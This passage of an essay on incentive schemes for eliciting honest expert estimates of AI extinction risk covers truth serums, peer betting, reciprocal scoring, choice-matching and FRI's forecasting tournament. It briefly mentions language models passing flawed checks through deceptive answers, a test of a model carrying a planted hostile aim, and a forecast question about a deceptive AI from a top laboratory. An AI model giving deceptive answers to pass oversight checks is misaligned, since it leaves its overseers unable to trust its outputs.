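The design favoured the flat fee. As Lehmann points out, telling the truth took no effort, so the fixed reward couldn't make the players who received it lazy, and many rounds of practice helped the other players to coordinate. The instructions also presented false claims as acceptable. Experts on extinction, by contrast, answer rarely, often under their own names, and may feel that lying would be wrong. But they have something like the players' record of past claims, because organisers publish survey results.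 If an organiser paid a panel every year for matching answers and published each year's median, the experts would soon know which number to repeat.

### Telling people that honesty pays

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards surprisingly common answers, is hard to explain. Prelec suggested in 2004 that organisers could instead assure respondents that honesty would earn them the most, and most experimenters have followed his advice. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that such experiments test only the effect of the assurance. People can't respond to a formula they have never seen, so they would presumably have given the same answers if the organiser had paid them at random.

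The assurance changed people's answers in experiments by Weaver and Prelec (2013), which Lehmann summarises. Participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Those who received the assurance claimed to recognise fewer items and were better at spotting the invented ones. In some versions, the experimenters paid a small sum for every item a participant claimed to recognise. People on a flat fee then claimed to recognise many more invented items, but the assurance removed almost all of this effect.

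Weaver and Prelec also asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity, and compared the answers with other people's real donations. Barrage and Lee (2010) made a similar comparison with students who voted on whether to fund a public good. The table gives the results as Lehmann reports them.

| | Real decision | Hypothetical, no assurance | Hypothetical, with assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
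| Share of earnings donated (Weaver and Prelec) | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Share voting to donate (Barrage and Lee) | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The assurance closed about 90% of the gap between what people said and what they did in the first study, and a little over a third of it in the second. Barrage and Lee found an effect only among women and inexperienced respondents. Lehmann infers that the method may not work on a panel of experienced men, which could describe many panels on AI risk.

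John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. One group received a link to Prelec's paper and the assurance that the Truth Serum rewards truthful answers. The other group had no incentive to be truthful. Those who received the assurance admitted to slightly more misconduct.

Other results are mixed. Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. The researchers couldn't see any individual's coin, but they knew how often heads should come up across the group. The assurance reduced the exaggeration. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that it didn't change what people said about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. In Schoenegger's survey on philosophical questions, it changed the answers to four of seven questions,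 but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

Researchers have tested the formula itself much less. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants received no assurance but saw their Truth Serum score after every answer, and their claims became more accurate as the survey went on. But Frank and colleagues found that showing people their scores added little to the effect of the assurance. Experts answering a single question about extinction would have no chance to learn from their scores.

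In most of these studies, respondents knew the true answer and had a reason to hide it. Some experts on extinction may be similar. An expert who believes 10% but says 1% to avoid looking foolish is like a psychologist who won't admit to dropping inconvenient data. An assurance might well persuade the expert to say 10%. It would help much less with a colleague who has never thought carefully about the question and has nothing to hide.

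### When the assurance is false

Honesty earns a respondent the most only if the other respondents are honest and the scheme's assumptions hold, which no organiser can know in advance. In the earlier example of Miller and colleagues' scheme, an alarmed expert loses money by being honest if she expects more than about 16% of her peers to play safe. An organiser who told her that honesty would earn her the most would be misleading her.

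Lehmann gives a case in which the promise appears to have been false. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the Truth Serum to reward experts for forecasts of energy prices several years ahead. The experts chose among seven ranges of price change. For the price of oil in Australia, experts who predicted a rise of either 11% to 25% or 51% or more would have earned a high score, while those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% would have received a negative one.

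These scores make no sense as a measure of accuracy, because a forecast in the middle can't be less accurate than the forecasts on both sides of it. Lehmann concludes that the Truth Serum's assumptions did not hold. In a small panel, a few people can determine whether an answer is surprisingly common. Suppose 30 experts predict on average that 20% of them will choose a certain range. If nine choose it, each of them scores about +0.41 for her answer, but if only three do, each scores about −0.69. An expert who expected a rise of 26% to 50% would have earned more by naming a range she thought less likely.

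John and colleagues asked the psychologists to estimate how many of their peers who had committed misconduct would admit it, so they evidently expected some respondents to lie. Such lies would undermine the promise.

Lehmann considers the assurance potentially deceptive and says that researchers have not examined its ethics properly. He compares it to an older technique in which psychologists attached people to a machine and told them it could detect lies. If respondents discover that such claims are unreliable, they may stop trusting researchers' instructions in general. The danger is greater for a panel on extinction than for an anonymous online survey, because the community is small, organisers go back to the same people, and some of them know enough game theory to check the claim.

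An organiser could instead tell experts that they can expect to earn the most by answering honestly if the others do too. This is closer to the truth but might be less persuasive. A warning might also work in place of the assurance. Barrage and Lee warned one group beforehand that people tend to exaggerate their generosity in hypothetical questions, and this worked as well as the assurance. Without making any claim about payment, an organiser could similarly tell experts that colleagues sometimes adjust their estimates to look sober or to raise the alarm, and ask them not to.

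### Paying people to find evidence

Incentives should help most when a good answer takes effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested this in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* with a scheme simple enough to explain in full. The organiser announces what share of people he expects to answer "yes". Someone who answers "yes" receives the actual share minus the expected share, multiplied by a fixed sum. Someone who answers "no" receives the same amount with the opposite sign. If everyone gives the same answer, the organiser cancels all the bets.

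In the example with a 5% risk and signals that are right 80% of the time, the organiser would announce that he expects 23% of a large panel to answer "alarming". An alarmed expert expects 30.4% to give that answer, so with $1,000 as the fixed sum she gains $74 on average by giving it herself. A reassured expert expects 20.8% and gains $22 on average by answering "reassuring". An expert who studies the evidence before answering therefore earns about $34 on average, and one who answers without looking at it earns nothing on average.

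Participants in the experiment guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could guess at once or first complete an unpaid task to see a marble drawn from the chosen box. One group received a flat fee, another used peer betting, and a third bet on the actual box. Compared with the flat fee, betting on the actual box raised the share of people who did the task by about 23 percentage points, and peer betting raised it by about 15. Lehmann notes that those who did the task predicted more accurately, and that nobody had told the participants that honesty would pay.

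Baillon and colleagues also used peer betting in a health survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked questions such as whether people had stood less than six feet from someone in a queue the day before, and used the previous week's answers as the expected share. More people admitted to breaking the guidelines under peer betting than under a flat fee, an increase of 10% according to Lehmann. A separate test showed that mentioning the previous week's figure did not alone explain the increase.

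This is the clearest evidence that a payment scheme explained to participants can change their behaviour even when no observed outcome determines the payment. The task was very different from estimating extinction risk, though, because a marble is unambiguous evidence that takes a few minutes' work to get. Participants in the health survey reported understanding the questions less well under peer betting, even though it is one of the simplest schemes. A closely related scheme, the Bayesian market, made no difference to honesty in a separate study by Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025).

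The organiser also needs respondents to agree beforehand on the expected share of "yes" answers. For a panel on extinction, he might use the share from the last survey. Suppose 40% of respondents to that survey put the risk above 5%, and he offers bets on whether the share will be higher this time. An optimist who has noticed her colleagues becoming more worried will gain by answering "yes", even though she still believes the risk is below 5%. Her answer then reflects where she thinks opinion is heading instead of her own estimate of the risk.

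### Forecasting as well as superforecasters do

The most encouraging test of accuracy was of reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people, randomly assigned to three groups.

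Everyone received $5. In one group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual results would win $100 each. In the second, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the organisers would draw five winners at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed to come closest to the actual results.

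Karger and colleagues measured each person's error as the squared difference between their middle forecast and the result. They adjusted the scale so that the random-prize group averaged zero, and lower scores are better. A few very poor forecasters raised the average, so the typical score is negative in every group. A second measure used all five points on each person's range, from the value they thought had a 5% chance of being too high to the value they thought had a 95% chance.

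| Group | People | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on the results | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, scored on the results | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the first measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on the results and clearly better than random prizes, even though the reciprocal group's prizes didn't depend on what happened. But the experiment can't rule out that reciprocal scoring is modestly worse than scoring on the results. Taking the reported standard errors at face value, the true difference between the two could be about 0.14 in either direction, and the whole gain over random prizes was only 0.18. The reciprocal group was significantly more accurate than the random-prize group on only two of the ten individual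 questions, with a third on the borderline.

On the second measure, the group scored on the results did slightly but significantly better, though this may be only weak evidence that its members knew more. The measure adds up the squared gaps between the result and all five points, so a forecaster can improve her expected score by moving the points closer together, even if she is unsure. The instructions to this group showed a narrower range winning, and its members' typical ranges were narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight questions and equally wide on the other two.

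The groups' instructions also differed in ways unrelated to payment. The organisers told the random-prize group to answer as they would in a chat with friends. They told the other two groups that the study was looking for new superforecasters, and also told the reciprocal group that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win. The experiment therefore tested a prize, an assurance and a serious tone together, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

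The main difficulty in applying the result to extinction is that participants were scored against superforecasters' answers. Reciprocal scoring was meant for two groups of equals, but superforecasters have far better records than these participants. Lehmann thinks this made honesty more attractive, because an ordinary person who believes that superforecasters know more has no better guide to their answers than her own best guess. But an AI expert who already knows what superforecasters say about extinction, and thinks they are wrong, would predict their answers better by repeating their estimates than by giving her own.

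Studies with less convenient reference groups have been less informative. Court and colleagues (2018) paid people when their forecasts of Australian box-office takings came close to the median forecast. These forecasts beat random guessing, but the same people did much better when the organisers scored them against actual takings. The questions also differed, so the payment may not have been the cause. Mandal and colleagues (2020) tried to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting, but payment can't draw out knowledge that respondents don't have, and Lehmann finds that every group's average error was larger than a random guesser's. Proxy scoring did improve judgements of unlikely events in the 2025 study described earlier.

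### Two teams that agreed

Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on a question nobody could resolve. In August 2020 they asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies, such as a national mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The forecasters had two weeks to answer, and each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their answers were to the other team's median.

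The teams had no contact but ranked the 13 policies in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method produces stable estimates. But the teams were bound to agree somewhat, because both could read the same epidemiological models and two of the policies were packages that each combined three of the others. Any sensible forecaster would expect a package to save more lives than any of its parts.

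Nobody can observe what a policy would have done, so the study provides no direct test of accuracy. Later research supports the teams' view that a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people would have done relatively little. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams considered the most effective single policy.

The teams also forecast total deaths with no change in policy, and these forecasts did resolve. The median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the panel typically gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000 deaths. The country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. This shows that capable people can work for two weeks under reciprocal scoring, agree closely about policies and still be badly wrong about the underlying danger. However, one bad miss doesn't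 discredit a method, and 2021 was hard to forecast from August 2020.

### Markets that settle on their own price

Some experimenters have tested markets in which the final price, rather than the outcome, determines what traders earn. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) asked people on Prolific to estimate the share of black balls in an urn. Each trader saw her own draws from the urn and the current market price. Half the markets paid traders according to the true share. The others stopped at a random moment and paid according to the closing price. Lehmann reports that the two kinds of market were equally accurate.

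The most likely explanation, which is less favorable to the design, is that participants misunderstood the rules. Few of them passed a comprehension check, so many may have thought they were trading on the contents of the urn. They also used play money, with a small bonus for the most successful trader. Extinction specialists would understand that only the price mattered, and so would anyone hoping to manipulate it.

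Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared an ordinary prediction market with three that paid traders according to the market's own price. One used the price when trading stopped at a random time, one used the price at a fixed stopping time, and one used the average price over the whole period. All three did slightly worse than the ordinary market. But only 78 people took part, about 20 for each design, and on yes-or-no questions the three groups paid on price did no better than chance. If those traders had no useful knowledge to begin with, the experiment can't show whether these designs lead people to reveal what they know.

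### When the respondent is a language model

Almost every human experiment has struggled to get participants to understand the payment rule, an obstacle that disappears when the respondent is a machine. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) propose using peer prediction to evaluate large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, and to continue their training. People often can't reliably check a model's answers to difficult questions, and models can pass a flawed check by giving deceptive answers.

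Training a model on a reward changes its behaviour directly, so the model doesn't need an explanation of the formula. Such training could be a useful stress test of a payment rule. It pushes the model towards whatever earns the highest reward, so it might reveal flaws faster than the players in Gao and colleagues' game did. It couldn't show how human experts respond to money, though, or to being told that honest answers pay best. Models trained on much the same text are also likely to share mistakes, which comparing their answers can't detect.

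### Honesty, effort and accuracy

Payment can affect how truthfully people report, how hard they work and how accurate their estimates are. Improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others.

Paying for honest answers makes most sense when respondents already have a reason to distort them, as some experts on extinction do. But payment by comparison can also create such a reason. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Some thought the other team was biased or lacked information they had. Seven had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The departures averaged only 15%, which would turn an estimate of 3% into about 2.6%. They could be much larger on extinction, where forecasters know the other camp's answer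 differs from theirs by a factor of eight.

Payment increases effort more reliably, but the increases in these experiments were small. In the Prolific study, people in the random-prize group typically spent 37 minutes on the survey, and those under reciprocal scoring spent 44, or about 40 seconds more per question. The reciprocal-scoring group also consulted slightly more sources. An extra 40 seconds is enough to look up last year's temperatures in Sydney, but it would add little to what a specialist has learned about AI risk over several years.

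Extra effort improved accuracy in Baillon and colleagues' experiment because every marble was evidence about which box was the right one. The superforecasters in the Prolific study worked for well over two hours, and their lead over the random-prize group was about three times as large as the gain from reciprocal scoring. Their skill may explain much of that lead, so we can't infer from it how much two hours of work would help anyone else. An organiser who wanted new evidence on extinction would have to pay for weeks of research. The two-week COVID-19 tournament came closest to that, but it had no flat-fee group, so we can't tell how much of the work the forecasters would have done without the bonus.

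## Can questions that will be answered take the place of the one that cannot?

An organiser who asks about next year's AI models can score experts against what happens, which rewards honesty whatever their colleagues say. He can't do this for extinction by 2100, but he can ask the same experts about events that should come earlier and try to infer something about extinction from their answers. The inference depends on a link between the two questions, and he usually has to assume at least part of it.

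In their 2022 report on existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon may have little to do with extinction, while the questions that matter most may not resolve for decades. They recommend clusters of early warning signs. Each sign should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with the other signs, so that it adds new information. For extinction, though, an organiser has to guess how strongly each sign correlates with the outcome, because no historical record contains both.

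Unless a named author supplies them, the calculations below have no published source.

### A small chance of being checked

Lehmann noted that honesty pays best even when an answer has only a small chance of being scored. An organiser can therefore check only a few answers and raise the stake to compensate. If one answer in a hundred will be checked, a stake of $100,000 gives experts the same incentive as $1,000 would if every answer were checked.

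A sponsor might put the extinction question on a list with 99 questions that resolve by 2030 and promise to score one of the hundred at random. This would give experts a reason to answer the 99 carefully, but not the extinction question, because the sponsor would have no outcome to score it against if it were drawn. Experts can see this in advance, so they lose nothing by answering that question carelessly.

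An expert's answers to some checkable questions limit what they can consistently answer to the uncheckable one. Humanity can't die out by 2030 unless at least a million people die by then, so an expert who gives the smaller disaster a 5% chance can't consistently give extinction by 2030 more than 5%. The organiser can rely on this limit because it follows from logic. But it is only an upper limit, consistent with an extinction estimate of 4% or one in a million, and it doesn't cover the decades after 2030.

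Random checks may be more useful for testing the premises of an expert's argument. Suppose an expert thinks the risk of extinction is low because she trusts a test for hidden hostility in AI systems. The organiser could pay a laboratory to try the test on a randomly chosen model in which engineers have planted a hostile aim, and pay the expert according to how accurately she forecasts the result. He would then have her honest forecast of the result, but he would still have to trust her judgement of how much the test matters for extinction.

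### Grouping experts by their answers

Choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, introduced, uses one question to reward honesty on another. Each respondent answers the question the organiser cares about and also does a second task that he can score. Her payment is

λ · S + (1 − λ) · S̄

where S is her own score on the second task, S̄ is the average score of the other people who gave the same answer as she did to the first question, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the standard version, the second task is to predict how other respondents will answer the first question. It can also be a forecast of something else, which would let an organiser connect extinction to an event that people will see.

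For example, he asks a panel whether the probability of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. He also asks for the probability that, by the end of 2029, an AI system will train a more capable successor with no human researchers involved. Suppose worried experts, whose honest answer to the first question is yes, give the milestone a 70% chance, and unworried experts give it 40%. In 2030 he calculates the Brier reward for every milestone forecast, on a scale of $1,000, and sets λ at one half.

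A worried expert expects to earn $790 for her own forecast. If she answers yes about extinction, she expects the same from her group, so her payment, which averages the two amounts, is $790. If she answers no, the organiser matches her with people who forecast 40%. She thinks they will average only $700, so her expected payment falls to $745. An unworried expert also expects to lose $45 by answering dishonestly. Each therefore has a reason to be honest about extinction, and the organiser can pay them in 2030.

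The expert's belief about extinction doesn't enter these calculations. She joins the group whose milestone forecasts she expects to score best. An expert might put extinction at 20% but expect slow progress and give the milestone a 35% chance. She thinks the unworried group's forecast of 40% is nearly right and the worried group's 70% is far off, so she expects to earn $60 more by denying that she is worried. With these numbers, everyone who puts the milestone below 55% expects to earn more by answering no, so the payment sorts experts by their views on the speed of AI research.

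The organiser therefore has to assume that people who agree about extinction will agree about the milestone, and that those who disagree about extinction will not. Cvitanić and colleagues call the first half of this assumption impersonal updating when the second task is to predict other people's answers. They concede that it will not hold exactly, but show that it is enough for each respondent's best prediction to be closer to those of her own group than to those of any other group. Experts can worry about extinction for different reasons, such as fast progress, careless companies or engineered viruses, so one milestone is unlikely to group all the worried experts together.

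In the standard version of choice-matching, respondents are paid only if every available answer was chosen by at least one other respondent. This discourages everyone from giving the same answer, because they would all earn nothing. It also rules out a continuous scale, since there must be fewer possible answers than respondents. A panel of 30 would have to choose among ranges of probability, and the organiser would have to pick ranges that some experts honestly believe. Like the earlier schemes, choice-matching can't prevent worried and unworried experts from giving each other's answers.

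One attraction is that busy experts can skip the second task, as long as enough other people make forecasts. The organiser can set λ to zero for these experts and pay them entirely according to the group they join.

Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried the generalised version in an online survey in Warsaw. They asked how much extra tax respondents would pay for solar panels in the city's public spaces, then sorted the amounts into ranges. The second question asked for an offer on a good that was really for sale. The researchers could replace a respondent's offer with that of someone who had given a similar amount for the solar panels. This gave her a reason to state an amount close to those given by people who shared her tastes.

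Respondents stated significantly higher values under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey. Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that this result can support the method, but nobody knew how much each person actually valued the panels, so the higher values may not have been more honest. A link between two purchases is also easier to believe than a link between an AI milestone and extinction.

### Events that would change experts' minds

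An organiser needs a way to find near-term events that bear on extinction. FRI, which ran the tournament on existential risk, looked for them by asking experts what would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that would raise or lower their estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the revised probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

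The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters answered all of them, spending about a minute on each, and then spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions from that list. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. This gap was partly by design, because the researchers had recruited sceptical superforecasters and concerned experts.

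To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used a measure called value of information. Let u be a person's probability of extinction now, c the probability she gives to the event, u₁ her probability of extinction if the event happens and u₀ her probability if it doesn't. The value of information is

c · D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) · D(u₀, u)

where D(a, u) = a · ln(a/u) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − u)) measures how far a new belief a lies from the old one. An event scores highly only if it would change the estimate a lot and also has a reasonable chance of happening. Dividing the result by −u · ln(u) − (1 − u) · ln(1 − u) gives the share of her present uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove.

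The table gives the averages for six questions that resolve by about 2030. The multiplier is how many times higher the estimate of extinction would be if the event happened.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Multiplier | Uncertainty removed | Experts: chance | Multiplier | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
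| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top laboratory's AI was deceptive | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
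| AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% | 57% | 0.8 | 0.15% |

On average, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But even the best 2030 question would remove less than 4% of a superforecaster's uncertainty and less than 2% of an expert's.

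The experts expected to learn more from later events. They thought that finding out whether anyone had built a general AI system safely aligned with human aims by 2070 would reduce their uncertainty by almost 15%.

The samples were too small to show that any one question was better than another. The superforecasters' top 2030 question got that rank because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise her estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. She expected the answer to remove 25% of her uncertainty. The other seven, on average, would not have changed their estimates.

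An organiser could also use these figures to choose a question for choice-matching. The two groups differed most about a deceptive AI system, at 32% and 66%. With λ at one half and $1,000 at stake, joining the wrong group would cost an expert about $58 on this question, compared with about $10 on the Turing test. But the deceptive system would multiply the experts' estimate of extinction by only 1.1, so a question can separate the two groups well even though its answer would hardly change what one of them believes about extinction.

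The organiser can score an expert's forecast of each event, but not the multipliers. Suppose she gives an event a 20% chance, and puts extinction at 10% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 2.8%. If the event's real chance is 40%, correcting her forecast would raise the estimate to 4.6%. If instead the 10% should have been 50%, the estimate would be 10.8%, and no outcome by 2030 could expose that error. FRI paid a fixed sum for the main survey, so the experts had no financial reason to work on the multipliers.

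McCaslin and colleagues propose using the trees to check, as the questions resolve, whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. Someone who said that an event would triple her estimate, but doesn't change it when the event happens, has either learned something else in the meantime or misjudged her own reasoning. This would test each forecaster's consistency, but a superforecaster and an expert could both revise exactly as promised and still disagree by a factor of 50.

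FRI has opened some of the questions to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks users to forecast extinction, four of the most informative events, and extinction given each event. The series closes in 2100, so the website can score the event forecasts within a few decades, but it can score the conditional forecasts only if humanity survives.

### What a later panel will say

An organiser could instead ask experts to predict what specialists will think about extinction once they have seen more evidence. In 2026 he might ask, "What average probability of extinction by 2100 will a panel of specialists give in 2036?" He could then pay each expert according to the squared gap between the prediction and the panel's figure, with smaller gaps earning more.

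Some forecasting questions already depend on someone's later judgement. In the conditional-tree study, one of the events superforecasters ranked highest is that AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050 and a panel then concludes that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of results from its 2022 tournament, mentions a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. To answer it, forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

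A panel in 2036 would have the advantage of having seen ten more years of AI development, while the last forecaster in a self-resolving market can only pool what people know today. As in that market, an expert can report what she believes if she trusts the panel to know all that she knows and to weigh it as she does.

This argument needs a correction for extinction, because the panel will meet only if humanity survives until 2036. Suppose an expert puts extinction by 2100 at 10%, including a 4% chance that it happens before the panel meets. If the panel meets, the remaining risk is 6 chances in 96, or 6.25%. She does best to report 6.25% instead of her actual estimate of 10%, even if she trusts the panel completely. An earlier panel would reduce this gap, but it would have less time to learn.

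The organiser must also trust the panel's judgement. An expert who expects the specialists of 2036 to underestimate the risk, perhaps because AI companies will employ most of them, can expect to earn most by predicting a low estimate. Published predictions might also influence the panel, and today's experts would then help to produce the answer that determines their pay.

A small panel's average can also move for reasons that are hard to identify. The superforecasters in the conditional-tree study put AI-caused extinction at 0.25% on average in July 2023. When seven of them worked through combinations of events in early 2024, the average was 0.94%. Two had raised their estimates substantially, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events or the exercise itself had changed their minds. An organiser who had promised to pay by the later average would have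 rewarded people for predicting either effect.

Karger and colleagues propose a faster version, which they call shadowing. Organisers pair each question that won't resolve for years with a reciprocal-scoring version, so forecasters get feedback within days. But this assumes that people who predict other forecasters well also predict the distant future well. Karger and colleagues would treat such scores warily, and consider them useful only if they reduce noise or bias in the estimates or help to predict events that do resolve.

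### Does near-term skill show who is right?

Even if near-term events reveal little about extinction, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions might show whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed its 2022 tournament partly to test this. It asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about human extinction. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

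Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models on mathematics problems, exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
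| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But the same advances probably produced all of them. If they are counted as a single typical result, they favour the experts by only about three to one. That is still much stronger evidence than survival to 2100 would give about extinction.

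However, it is evidence about the speed of AI progress. Applying it to extinction requires assuming that people who foresee what AI can do also judge its dangers well. The forecasters in the conditional-tree study saw only a weak connection between AI's capabilities and its dangers. A machine that passed the Turing test would hardly have changed the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk and would have slightly lowered the experts' estimates.

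The climate questions are another reason for caution. Both groups expected green technology to develop faster than it did, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

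Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

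FRI then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently favour high or low estimates, so giving them more weight would provide no clear reason to raise or lower the tournament's figures.

A weak relationship could still exist. Even if all 169 people answered every relevant question, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If half of the variation in accuracy scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14, which is below that threshold. The resolved questions tested forecasts over about three years, and skill at that range may not extend to forecasts for 2100.

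More questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. If he says artificial general intelligence exists, the answer will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. FRI plans to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. That would be a better test, but it would still show only what good forecasters believe about extinction.

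### Choosing forecasters before anything resolves

In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) looked for good forecasters without waiting for any outcomes. They scored each person by comparing her answers with other people's across many questions, using five schemes that included proxy scoring, surrogate scoring and Correlated Agreement. For each question, they combined the forecasts of the top-scoring 10% of people, or of the top ten people if that was more.

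Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 sets of real forecasts, checking the combined estimates against the outcomes. Across the sets, the selected groups consistently beat four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. Which of the five schemes picked the forecasters made no significant difference. They conclude that an organiser can find a smaller, smarter crowd before learning any of the answers.

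To use the method for extinction, the organiser must trust that forecasters who agree with their peers are more accurate on this question too. They may simply be in the majority. Suppose he applies proxy scoring to the extinction estimates themselves, and 80 of 100 forecasters say 0.4% while 20 say 3%. The average is 0.92%, which is closer to 0.4%, so the ten best scorers all say 0.4%. If 20 had said 0.4% and 80 had said 3%, the ten best would all say 3%. Either way, selecting the best scorers excludes the minority without any evidence that it is wrong.

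Another problem is that one of the two formulas Wang and colleagues use to combine the selected forecasts would make small probabilities much smaller. It averages the logarithms of the forecasters' odds and then doubles the result, because plain averages tend to be too close to 50% on ordinary questions. If every selected expert put extinction at 1%, this formula would return about 0.01%. The other formula, a plain average, would return 1%.

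The organiser could avoid rewarding agreement about extinction by choosing forecasters according to their peer scores on near-term questions alone. But those scores are a substitute for accuracy, and FRI has already ranked its participants by actual accuracy on 38 such questions. That ranking gave no clear reason to prefer high or low estimates of extinction risk.

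## What do the existing surveys of existential risk measure?

The most widely quoted estimates of extinction risk from AI, 3% and 0.38% by 2100, come from the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held in 2022. Both figures are medians of volunteers' personal estimates. FRI used proper scoring rules and reciprocal scoring in the tournament, but it paid nobody for these personal estimates. To interpret the medians, a reader needs to know who volunteered, exactly what they were asked and how much their answers varied.

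The calculations below have no published source unless a named author supplies them.

### How the tournament ran

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. In a post written with FRI, Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. The same post reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two counts are probably swapped.

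Ezra Karger of FRI told 80,000 Hours how the organisers recruited participants. They wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, climate change, biological risk or nuclear risk, and asked their own contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts. According to the procedure quoted in a reader's comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, two analysts judged each applicant's publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

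Every participant estimated the chances of extinction and of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered a random selection of 45 questions about nearer events and trends. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The definition of a catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long.

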